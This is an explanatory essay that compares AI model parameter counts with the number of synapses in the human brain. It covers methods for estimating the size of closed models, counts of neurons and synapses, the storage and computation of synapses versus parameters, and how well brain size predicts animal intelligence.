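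### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, which may be larger than any open model. Outsiders can make rough guesses from a model's speed and price, but speed and price also depend on the hardware, how many users share it and the company's profit margin.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to infer a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to have stored a fact such as the year a small university was founded. Because a network can store only a limited amount of information per parameter, recalling more such facts should require more parameters.

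Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal. A harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, and many of the hardest ask about the work of little-known computer scientists. He tested 89 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

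A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

- A is the model's average score over the seven tiers. A perfect score is 1.
- N is its total number of parameters, in billions.
- α (alpha) and β (beta) are constants, which Li estimated at 0.147 and 0.132.

The line fitted well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for) of 0.917. Li then used the formula in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. For a score of 0.72, log₁₀(N) is (0.72 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147 = 4, which gives an estimated size of 10⁴ billion, or 10 trillion, parameters. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 9.7 trillion.

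An error of only 0.05 in the score changes the estimated size by a factor of 2.2. The largest open model Li tested had 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 also assumes that the same line holds at six times that size.

### The critique of Li's estimates

Sturb and LawrenceC, two researchers who write on the forum LessWrong, reran Li's code and found two serious problems (*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, 2026).

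One problem was in the scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a tier. Li wrote that he had left these negative scores as they were, but his code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. With negative scores raised to zero, the average score rose by about 0.52 between models with under 1 billion parameters and those with over 500 billion. With negative scores kept, it rose by 0.90. Li's line was therefore too shallow for the scoring he had described, and a shallower line implies a larger model for the same high score.

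Some of the questions were also faulty. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly among the harder ones. For instance, Greenland is the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names that several researchers share.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't have much confidence in the new estimate either. They take the size of the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices.

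Li largely agreed in a reply under the post. He wrote that he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, and that "no single point estimate is honest". His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across ten combinations of scoring rules and reference models.

In July 2026 he revised the paper. The new version has no penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and fits its line to 93 open models, with an R² of 0.910. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range may be too narrow, because only two of the model sizes used to fit the line were around a trillion or more.

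The method can be off by a factor of seven. It estimates that Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, has about 490 billion. It also underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer, because it treats a refusal as a lack of knowledge. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The estimates are accurate enough to suggest that some closed models have trillions of parameters, but not to rank those models against Kimi K3 by size.

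Another of Li's findings held up better. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active ones did, with an R² of 0.79 against 0.51 in the original paper and 0.67 against 0.41 in the revision. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that these figures exaggerate the difference, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a trend is hard to find in such a narrow range. When Li predicted each model's size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. But Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed the main point with other comparisons. A model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, holds about as much factual knowledge as a dense model with 600 billion.

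A model's total parameter count is the better measure of how much it can store, while the number of parameters active for each token is a better guide to how much computation it does per token. Anyone comparing a model with the brain has to specify which count they are using.

### Counting neurons

Most estimates of the number of synapses depend partly on the number of neurons. For a long time, researchers counted neurons in thin slices of brain under a microscope and multiplied up. This works badly for a whole brain, because some regions are far more densely packed than others. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that gets rid of the unevenness by turning the tissue into a liquid:

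1. Harden the tissue with a preservative, then grind it up in detergent. The cells' outer membranes dissolve, but their nuclei survive. Nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus.
2. Stain the nuclei and shake the liquid until they are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few small samples under a microscope, and multiply by the volume of the liquid.
4. Add an antibody that attaches to a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in those of other cells, and count the share of nuclei that it marks.

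Suppose a piece of brain makes 100 millilitres of liquid, and a 0.0001-millilitre sample contains 200 nuclei. The piece then contained 200 million cells. If the antibody marks 40% of the nuclei, 80 million of the cells were neurons.

Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel, Lent and their colleagues used this method on human brains in 2009. They found an average of 86 billion neurons and about 85 billion other cells, mostly glia, which support and protect neurons. The similar numbers were surprising at the time because textbooks often claimed that glia outnumbered neurons ten to one. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* reports finding no research behind that claim.

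The standard figure of 86 billion comes from only four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. The counts had a standard deviation of about 8 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73 to 99 billion for the average among men of that age. The antibody also misses a few types of neuron. In 2025, the mathematician Alain Goriely argued in the journal *Brain* that the evidence did not justify such a precise number, and Lent defended the figure in a reply. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with parameters, because an error of 15% is tiny compared with the uncertainty about synapses.

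### Sampling synapses

The gap at a typical synapse is about 20 nanometres wide, too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to show, so researchers use electron microscopes. They can examine only a minute part of the brain with these. A common method is to cut two extremely thin neighbouring slices and count the synapses that appear in one but not the other, so that a synapse extending through several slices isn't counted twice. Researchers repeat this at randomly chosen places to get an average density, then multiply it by the volume of the region to estimate the total.

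Most of this work has been on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It is about 2.5 millimetres thick and would cover about 2,000 square centimetres if flattened, so its volume is about 500 cubic centimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁴ cubic micrometres. If the samples average 0.3 synapses per cubic micrometre, the cortex has 0.3 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

An error in the measured synapse density causes the same percentage error in the estimated total. For example, tissue often shrinks during preparation. If it shrinks by 10% in each dimension, it keeps 73% of its volume, and the measured density is 37% higher than it was in the living brain.

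AI Impacts cites studies that found about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, with an average of 7,000 synapses each. That gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The neocortex makes up most of the cortex, for which textbook figures range from 0.6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

AI Impacts could not find convincing measurements of synapse density for the rest of the brain, so it extrapolated from the neocortex. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. If its share of the synapses lies between those figures, the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex, or 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. The estimate is a reasonable guess, but the volume figure is a poor guide to the neocortex's share of synapses. 80% of the brain is about 1,000 cubic centimetres, twice the volume of the cortical sheet, so the figure must include the white matter underneath,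 which consists mainly of long fibres and has very few synapses.

### One cubic millimetre of cortex

The most detailed map of human cortex so far shows how easily an average can go wrong. Surgeons treating a woman for epilepsy removed a small piece of healthy tissue to reach the damaged area beneath it. Researchers at Harvard and Google cut the sample into more than 5,000 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to trace the cells. The map, published in 2024, covers about one cubic millimetre and contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

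Dividing the number of synapses by the number of cells gives about 2,600 synapses per cell. But most of the cells are glia or belong to blood vessels, and only about 16,000 are neurons, so the average per neuron is about 9,400. Confusing the two averages causes an error of a factor of 3.6.

A second mistake is to multiply the average number of synapses per neuron in the cortex by all the neurons in the brain. In Azevedo and colleagues' count, about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement. Most of those are granule cells, tiny neurons that receive only a few inputs each.

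| Average from the sample | Multiplied by | Total synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 per cell | 16 billion neurons in the cortex | 0.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9,400 per neuron | 16 billion neurons in the cortex | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9,400 per neuron | 86 billion neurons in the brain | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Only the middle row combines numbers that belong together. The other two differ by a factor of almost 20, though all three start from the same piece of tissue. The mistake in the last row is common. AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had multiplied 7,000 synapses per neuron by 100 billion neurons to get 7 × 10¹⁴, although Wikipedia's source gave 7,000 as the average for the neocortex only.

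The cerebellum probably adds little to the total. If each of its 69 billion neurons received five inputs, that would be about 3 × 10¹¹ synapses, a fraction of a percent of the number in the cortex. Its Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 synapses each, but there are only tens of millions of them. Thirty million Purkinje cells with that many synapses each would have 6 × 10¹² in all, about 4% of the cortical total.

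The middle row is uncertain too. Multiplying the sample's synapses per cubic millimetre by the volume of the cortex, about 500,000 cubic millimetres, gives 0.75 × 10¹⁴ synapses, half as many as multiplying its synapses per neuron by the number of neurons in the cortex. The two estimates differ because the sample has about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, while the cortex as a whole averages about twice that. The sample is one piece of tissue from one patient, so it may not be typical.

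### The usual range

Writers who compare brains with AI usually estimate that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics, compares this range with 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters for the largest networks. The parameter range is already out of date, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 × 10¹² parameters.

The top of the synapse range, 10¹⁵, looks too high for an adult. The cerebellum's neurons have few synapses on average, and fewer than a billion neurons lie outside both it and the cortex. So the 16 billion neurons in the cortex would need around 60,000 synapses each on average to reach that total, more than six times the average in the 2024 sample. The figure may come partly from estimates for young children. The Wikipedia passage that AI Impacts examined gives 10¹⁵ for a three-year-old and 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ for an adult, because the number falls as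 the brain matures. The bottom of the range is much closer to the measurements, though some are even lower.

### The raw ratios

Dividing the two ends of the usual range by the sizes of the two models gives the number of synapses in a human brain for each parameter:

| | Parameters | With 10¹⁴ synapses | With 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, total | 2.8 trillion | 36 | 360 |
| Kimi K3, active | 104 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
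| Mistral Large 4, total | 1 trillion | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mistral Large 4, active | 49 billion | 2,000 | 20,000 |

AI Impacts' narrower estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would give about 64 to 114 synapses per parameter for Kimi K3, or 1,700 to 3,100 counting only active parameters. For GPT-5.5, Li's revised parameter range and the low synapse count give 7 to 67 synapses per parameter.

For Kimi K3, the choice between total and active parameters changes the ratio of parameters to synapses by a factor of 27, while the range of synapse counts changes it by a factor of only 10. A writer can therefore make the same model look close to the brain in size or tiny beside it by choosing which counts to use. Total parameters divided by the lowest synapse count give a ratio about 270 times as large as active parameters divided by the highest.

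## Whether one parameter can stand for one synapse

The figure of 36 synapses for each of Kimi K3's parameters is a fair comparison of size only if one synapse does about as much as one parameter. The more parameters it takes to do the work of one synapse, the larger the brain is relative to the model. That number depends on which property of a synapse one compares.

### How much a synapse could store

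Storage is measured in bits. One bit can distinguish 2 possibilities, 2 bits can distinguish 4, and about 4.7 bits can distinguish 26, because 2^4.7 is about 26.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths. They studied the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, where many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs that stick out from the receiving cell's branches. Larger spines generally have stronger synapses, so the researchers used size as a measure of strength. They compared pairs of spines on the same branch that received signals from the same fibre. The two synapses in each pair have had the same history, so learning should have made them equally strong. Any difference in size indicates how imprecisely learning sets a synapse's strength.

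The calculation went as follows:

1. In a typical pair, one spine's head had about 12% more volume than the other's. There were 17 pairs.
2. Across the sample, the largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
3. For an observer to tell two neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in psychology, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it.
4. The number of sizes that fit into the range is ln 60 ÷ ln 1.17, or about 26.

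A stricter threshold of 76% leaves 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

The brain cannot read such a precise value from one signal, because a synapse often releases no chemical when a pulse arrives. If a synapse responds to 10% of pulses, averaging out the randomness to the same precision takes about 1,300 pulses, or about 22 minutes at one pulse per second.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the spines from one of the rats and found 24 sizes, with a standard error of more than 5. A synapse's size would carry 4.59 bits if all 24 were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used another method and found only 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine in various mammalian brains, or 4 to 10 sizes.

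The part that learning controls may be smaller still. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* divides synapse size in the mouse visual cortex into a part with two possible values and a part that varies smoothly. When two synapses connected the same two cells, their two-valued parts usually matched but their smooth parts did not. The smooth part may therefore be mostly random fluctuation, which would leave about 1 bit per synapse for learning. The rat pairs were only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, and Bartol and colleagues could not tell whether synapses farther apart would match as closely.

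### How much a parameter stores

A parameter often takes up 16 bits of computer memory, which gives it 65,536 possible settings. Models store much less than 16 bits of knowledge in each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much by training models on invented facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used the same method:

1. Invent a large number of people and choose their details at random from lists of known length. A birth date with 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years has 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits.
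2. Train a model on short biographies of these people.
3. Use the model's prediction loss to calculate how uncertain it still is. If its uncertainty about a birth date equals a choice among four dates, 2 bits remain and it has learned 14.
4. Add up the bits learned about everyone and divide by the number of parameters.

A model with 25 million parameters that learned 50 bits about each of a million people would store 2 bits per parameter. That is roughly the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for models trained on each fact 1,000 times. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) notes that the rate fell to 1 bit for models trained on each fact 100 times. Mixture-of-experts models kept nearly all their capacity, which is further evidence that total parameters are the right count for storage.

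In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure by training models on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers gave models of each size more data until the amount memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers, so the result depends on the network and the task.

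*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model that saw each fact in Wikidata, a public database, 100 times would need about a trillion parameters to memorise them all.

The number of values a parameter can take is only loosely related to how much it stores. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding a trained model's parameters to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7.

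Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models in which most parameters could only be −1, 0 or 1, so each of these could hold at most 1.58 bits. With a standard training schedule, the 25-million-parameter models peaked at about 0.4 bits per parameter and then lost most of what they had learned. The largest models, with 50 million parameters, ended with 6% of the capacity of ordinary ones. Changing how the size of the training steps fell over time raised their capacity more than fourfold. Much of the shortfall therefore came from unstable training. The number of possible values limits how much a parameter can store, and the learning process determines how much of that capacity a model uses.

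### Capacity and knowledge

The totals below use the low synapse count and Kimi K3's total parameters. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits.

| | Units | Bits per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, all distinguishable sizes | 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| Brain, two sizes per synapse | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 12.5 terabytes |
| Kimi K3, random sequences | 2.8 × 10¹² | 3.6 | 1.3 terabytes |
| Kimi K3, facts | 2.8 × 10¹² | 2 | 0.7 terabytes |

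*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain, with up to 10¹⁵ synapses, holds 59 to 590 terabytes of long-term information. That is 10 to 84 times the model's total.

However, the figures for synapses and parameters measure different things. The 4.7 bits come from counting the states a synapse can have, so they correspond to a parameter's 16 bits of memory. The 2 bits measure facts that a model has learned and can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly argues that counting states in the brain gives an upper limit that only an observer with direct access to every synapse could reach, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons.

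The low-precision models suggest a rough correction. A synapse has about 4.7 bits of precision, which falls between a 4-bit parameter, storing 0.7 bits of knowledge, and an 8-bit parameter, storing 2. If synapses used their precision as efficiently as these parameters do, one synapse would store as much knowledge as 0.35 to 1 ordinary parameters. The analogy is loose because Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters after training, whereas a brain learns with imprecise synapses from the start.

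New memories also overwrite old ones. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how this affects storage in synapses with a limited number of strengths. Up to a critical number of synapses per neuron, similar to that in real brains, such synapses store about as much as ones with unlimited precision. Beyond that number, capacity grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so four times as many synapses would store twice as much.

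What people can deliberately recall probably takes up very little of their synapses' total capacity. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an estimate by Zheng and Meister that people process about 10 bits per second when they speak, read, type or memorise digits. At that rate, 80 years without sleep would come to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about a twenty-thousandth of the capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each. But the senses take in around 10⁹ bits per second, and learning to see or walk may store far more information in the synapses than people can deliberately recall.

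### Imitating a whole neuron

A synapse might be worth many parameters if its neuron does complicated processing. Unlike a unit in an artificial network, a real neuron can combine signals in its branches before they reach the cell body. Patel and colleagues explain that a branch can respond strongly to inputs that arrive together and weakly to the same inputs spread over time, and that some branches respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once.

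David Beniaguev and colleagues measured this complexity in work published in 2021. They simulated a large neuron from a rat's cortex in detail, fed it random signals through 1,278 inputs, and recorded its voltage and pulses every millisecond. They then trained artificial networks to predict these outputs from the same inputs. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When the researchers removed the simulated NMDA receptors, which detect coincidences, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

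Carlsmith's calculation of the compute needed to run the network also gives the network's size. Each layer takes in 35 milliseconds of input, so the first layer has 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, weights. The other six have 3.4 million between them. Dividing the total of about 9.2 million by 1,278 inputs gives about 7,200 parameters per synapse. The network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to run, and Carlsmith multiplies this by 10¹¹ neurons to get 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain. That figure is high because it treats the cerebellum's tiny granule cells like large cortical neurons. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives about 3 × 10²⁰.

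There are good reasons to think 7,200 is far too high. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller one. They also required the network to match the voltage and the timing of pulses with great precision, which the brain may not need. Most importantly, a system can be hard to predict without doing anything equally sophisticated. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does.

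The 9.2 million weights describe how one kind of cell responds and are not separate memories. A simulation of many such cells could therefore reuse the weights and store only the differences between cells.

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing their idea by teaching a real neuron of this type to recognise handwritten digits, which their network could learn to do. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons perform complex computations. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work.

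In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a simpler network, with just two layers, to explain 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model. A one-layer network explained 82%. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Carlsmith's project and now Anthropic's chief executive, argued more generally that modelling a neuron takes little computation, because its branches form a tree and each input passes through only a limited number of combining steps.

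In Carlsmith's example, a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total to only 1,120. With as many branch functions as inputs, the total would be about eleven times the original. One expert whom Carlsmith consulted was unconvinced, and active branches can send signals back along the dendritic tree, so the argument does not rule out a higher total. But it makes 1 to 11 FLOP per input more plausible than thousands.

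### Operations per second

Synapses also work much less often than parameters do. Carlsmith estimates the computation involved in passing signals between neurons with this formula:

FLOP per second = number of synapses × pulses per second × FLOP per pulse

- He takes the number of synapses to be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.
- He assumes that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100, but the brain could not supply the energy. One calculation he cites found that an average of 1.8 pulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.
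- He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each pulse that reaches a synapse. A computer could represent the shift in the receiving cell's voltage with a single addition. The higher figure allows for details such as how the effect of a pulse fades.

Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith finds it plausible that this range also covers learning and the processes that determine when neurons fire. Very simple models of firing need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for 86 billion neurons. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model would need about 10¹⁷ for the same number of neurons.

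Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a well-designed machine might need less.

Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7 pulses per second, which gives 7 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second across 10¹⁴ synapses. Kimi K3 uses each of its 104 billion active parameters about once per token, and each use takes roughly two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. The number of uses per second therefore depends on the model's speed. People speak at about 200 words a minute, which is 6.7 tokens per second at Olin-Ammentorp's figure of two tokens per word. The last row of the table assumes 50 tokens per second.

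| | Times each unit works per second | Total uses per second | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10¹⁴ synapses | 0.7 | 7 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kimi K3 at speaking pace | 6.7 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second | 50 | 5 × 10¹² | 10¹³ |

When a model runs at 50 tokens per second, it uses each active parameter about 70 times as often as the brain uses a synapse. But the brain has about 1,000 times as many synapses as the model has active parameters, so it still does 7 to 700 times as much computation per second as the model.

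That comparison is for a single conversation. Companies usually process many users' requests together, so a chip can load each parameter once and use it for every request. A brain cannot share its synapses among separate conversations like this. A server running 100 conversations at 50 tokens per second each would perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with the same parameters, which is within the range for a brain.

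### Wiring

The brain also stores information in which cells connect. In a basic layer of an artificial network, every input connects to every output, so the pattern of connections carries no extra information. Training can effectively remove a connection by setting its weight to zero, but zero is already counted among the values the parameter can store.

*Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* compares the information in connections and strengths. Dividing its formula for connections by the number of existing synapses gives:

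bits of wiring per synapse = [−ρ × log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) × log₂ (1 − ρ)] ÷ ρ

Here ρ is the share of possible connections that exist. Between two parts of the mouse hippocampus it is about 6%, which gives 5.5 bits per synapse for the wiring. Adding 4.7 bits for strength brings the total to about 10 bits, more than double the estimate from strength alone.

The number of bits needed to identify a neuron's partner grows with the number of possible partners. Picking out one of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex takes about 34 bits. But most fibres reach only a small part of the brain, so most neurons have fewer possible partners than that. *On human nanoscale synaptome* finds that the storage needed to describe the brain's synapses also depends on whether the description covers only the connections or includes their locations and shapes.

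Much of the wiring is also not learned. Genes guide fibres towards the right regions, and chance affects where they end up. The human genome contains about 6 × 10⁹ bits, too few to specify each of 10¹⁴ connections, but experience need not have determined the rest. The wiring raises the number of parameters equivalent to one synapse only to the extent that learning changed it or evolution made it useful.

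### Parameter reuse

A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so it can use what it learns about the word "bank" wherever the word appears. People also reuse their synapses from one word to the next, because they hear or read words in sequence. For text, models and people therefore differ mainly in speed, which the figures for operations per second already include.

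Reusing parameters matters more for information that arrives all at once. A common type of vision network divides a picture into 196 patches and applies the same parameters to each. The brain's early visual areas use different cells for different parts of the scene, and a synapse in one place cannot do the work of a synapse in another. A brain that analysed each patch in the same way would need 196 copies of the circuit, so one synapse would be equivalent to about 0.005 parameters.

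### Synapses that keep changing

Synapses, unlike a released model's parameters, change with use, and the amount of information a synapse can store is not fixed either. Samavat et al. (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, studied synapses in one layer of the hippocampus after a treatment that strengthens them. Within half an hour, the spines had spread across ten distinguishable sizes, or about 3 bits, and the effect lasted at least two hours.

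A synapse that changes constantly is more useful than a fixed parameter, because brains can use new information immediately, as Olin-Ammentorp points out. In gradient descent, a training step takes about three times as much computation as running the network. If learning from each signal required as much computation in the brain, the brain's operations per second would roughly triple. But a synapse that keeps changing can lose information it has stored. A model keeps temporary information in its context instead, so counting only its parameters leaves out part of its memory.

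### The share that runs the body

Some of the brain's work has no counterpart in a language model. Olin-Ammentorp notes that while a person speaks, the brain is also processing sights and sounds and keeping the body's internal conditions stable. Leaving out the synapses that do this work would lower the number of synapses per parameter in a comparison with a text-only model.

The parts of the brain that keep the body alive probably hold a small share of its synapses. Fewer than a billion neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum, including those that control breathing and heart rate. With 10,000 synapses each, a billion neurons would have 10¹³ synapses, a tenth of the low estimate for the whole brain.

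Sensing and movement use many more synapses, because large areas of the cortex serve them. If they used half of all synapses, leaving them out would halve the exchange rate. But people also use these areas to imagine objects and plan actions, so leaving them out entirely would exclude some of the synapses used for thought.

Many synapses may also contribute little. *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* estimates that up to 85% of the roughly 35,000 synapses on a Purkinje cell in a mouse's cerebellum are inactive or only weakly active. Purkinje cells are too few to affect the brain's total much, but if 85% of synapses in the cortex were like this too, the average number of parameters needed to stand for one synapse would fall by a factor of almost seven.

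### The range of exchange rates

The table shows how many parameters one synapse would be equivalent to. The rates for operations count active parameters, and the other rates count total parameters.

| Property | Low rate | High rate | Powers of ten between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in strengths | 0.07 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Storage in strengths and wiring | 2.8 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Operations per second | 0.001 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
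| Reuse across an image | 0.005 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Imitating a neuron | 1 | 7,200 | 3.9 |

For strengths, the low rate of parameters per synapse is 0.25 bits per synapse, the lowest estimate Carlsmith lists, divided by Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter. The high rate is Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits per synapse divided by the 0.8 bits per parameter measured in small transformers. The rates for wiring use 4.7 bits plus either 5.5 or 34 bits per synapse. For operations, the low rate assumes 0.1 pulses per second, 1 FLOP per pulse and a model producing 50 tokens per second. The high rate assumes 1 pulse per second, 100 FLOP per pulse and a model producing tokens at speaking pace.

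Estimates of the number of parameters equivalent to one synapse range from 0.001 to 7,200, a span of almost seven powers of ten. At the lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ synapses correspond to 10¹¹ active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3 has. At the highest, they correspond to about 7 × 10¹⁷ parameters, roughly 260,000 times Kimi K3's total parameter count.

The rate depends most on how much of a neuron's internal behaviour a machine has to reproduce. That assumption alone changes the rate by almost four powers of ten. The range for operations is just as wide, but it comes from three assumptions, each of which changes the rate by at most a factor of 100. If a machine only has to do what a neuron contributes to a task, the highest rate in the table falls from 7,200 to 50, and even 50 counts every connection in the brain as useful knowledge.

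## What the comparison has predicted, and where it failed

A count can track ability even when nobody knows exactly what one unit does, so counting parameters and synapses may be useful despite the huge range of exchange rates between them. Its record of predictions is a separate test. Predictions about animals are the simplest, because they compare brains with brains and need no exchange rate.

### Brain size and animal ability

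Bigger counts don't necessarily mean more intelligence, since elephants have more neurons than people but are not more intelligent. According to *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, an adult elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms, roughly three times as much as a person's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, also three times the human figure.

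But 251 billion of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they may help with sensing and movement. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex. Counting only cortical neurons therefore ranks humans above elephants, as most people would expect.

The number of synapses, which people compare with parameters, probably does not put humans ahead of elephants. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of the human one, and among primates the number of synapses per cubic millimetre varies little between species. If elephants have a similar density, their cortex has about twice as many synapses as ours.

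Whales are a problem even for predicting intelligence from the number of cortical neurons. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice the human number. This count is in dispute, because Herculano-Houzel's group predicted from whales' hoofed relatives that whale cortices would have fewer neurons than ours. If the count is right, either cortical neuron numbers are a poor guide to intelligence across such different animals or pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have recognized.

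Adjusting brain size for body size ranks people above elephants, but it misranks some other primates. The usual measure is the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. Elephants score about 2 and people more than 7. But some capuchin monkeys score well above gorillas, which generally do better on cognitive tests. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted the abilities of non-human primates better than the quotient did.

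Birds are the clearest case against comparing brains by absolute size. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. *Bird brains* reports that these birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass, and had a larger share of them in the forebrain, which contains the pallium, the bird counterpart of the mammalian cortex.

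| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 5 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

A raven's brain weighs about a quarter as much as a capuchin's but has a similar number of neurons in the pallium, the region that matters most for flexible behaviour. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

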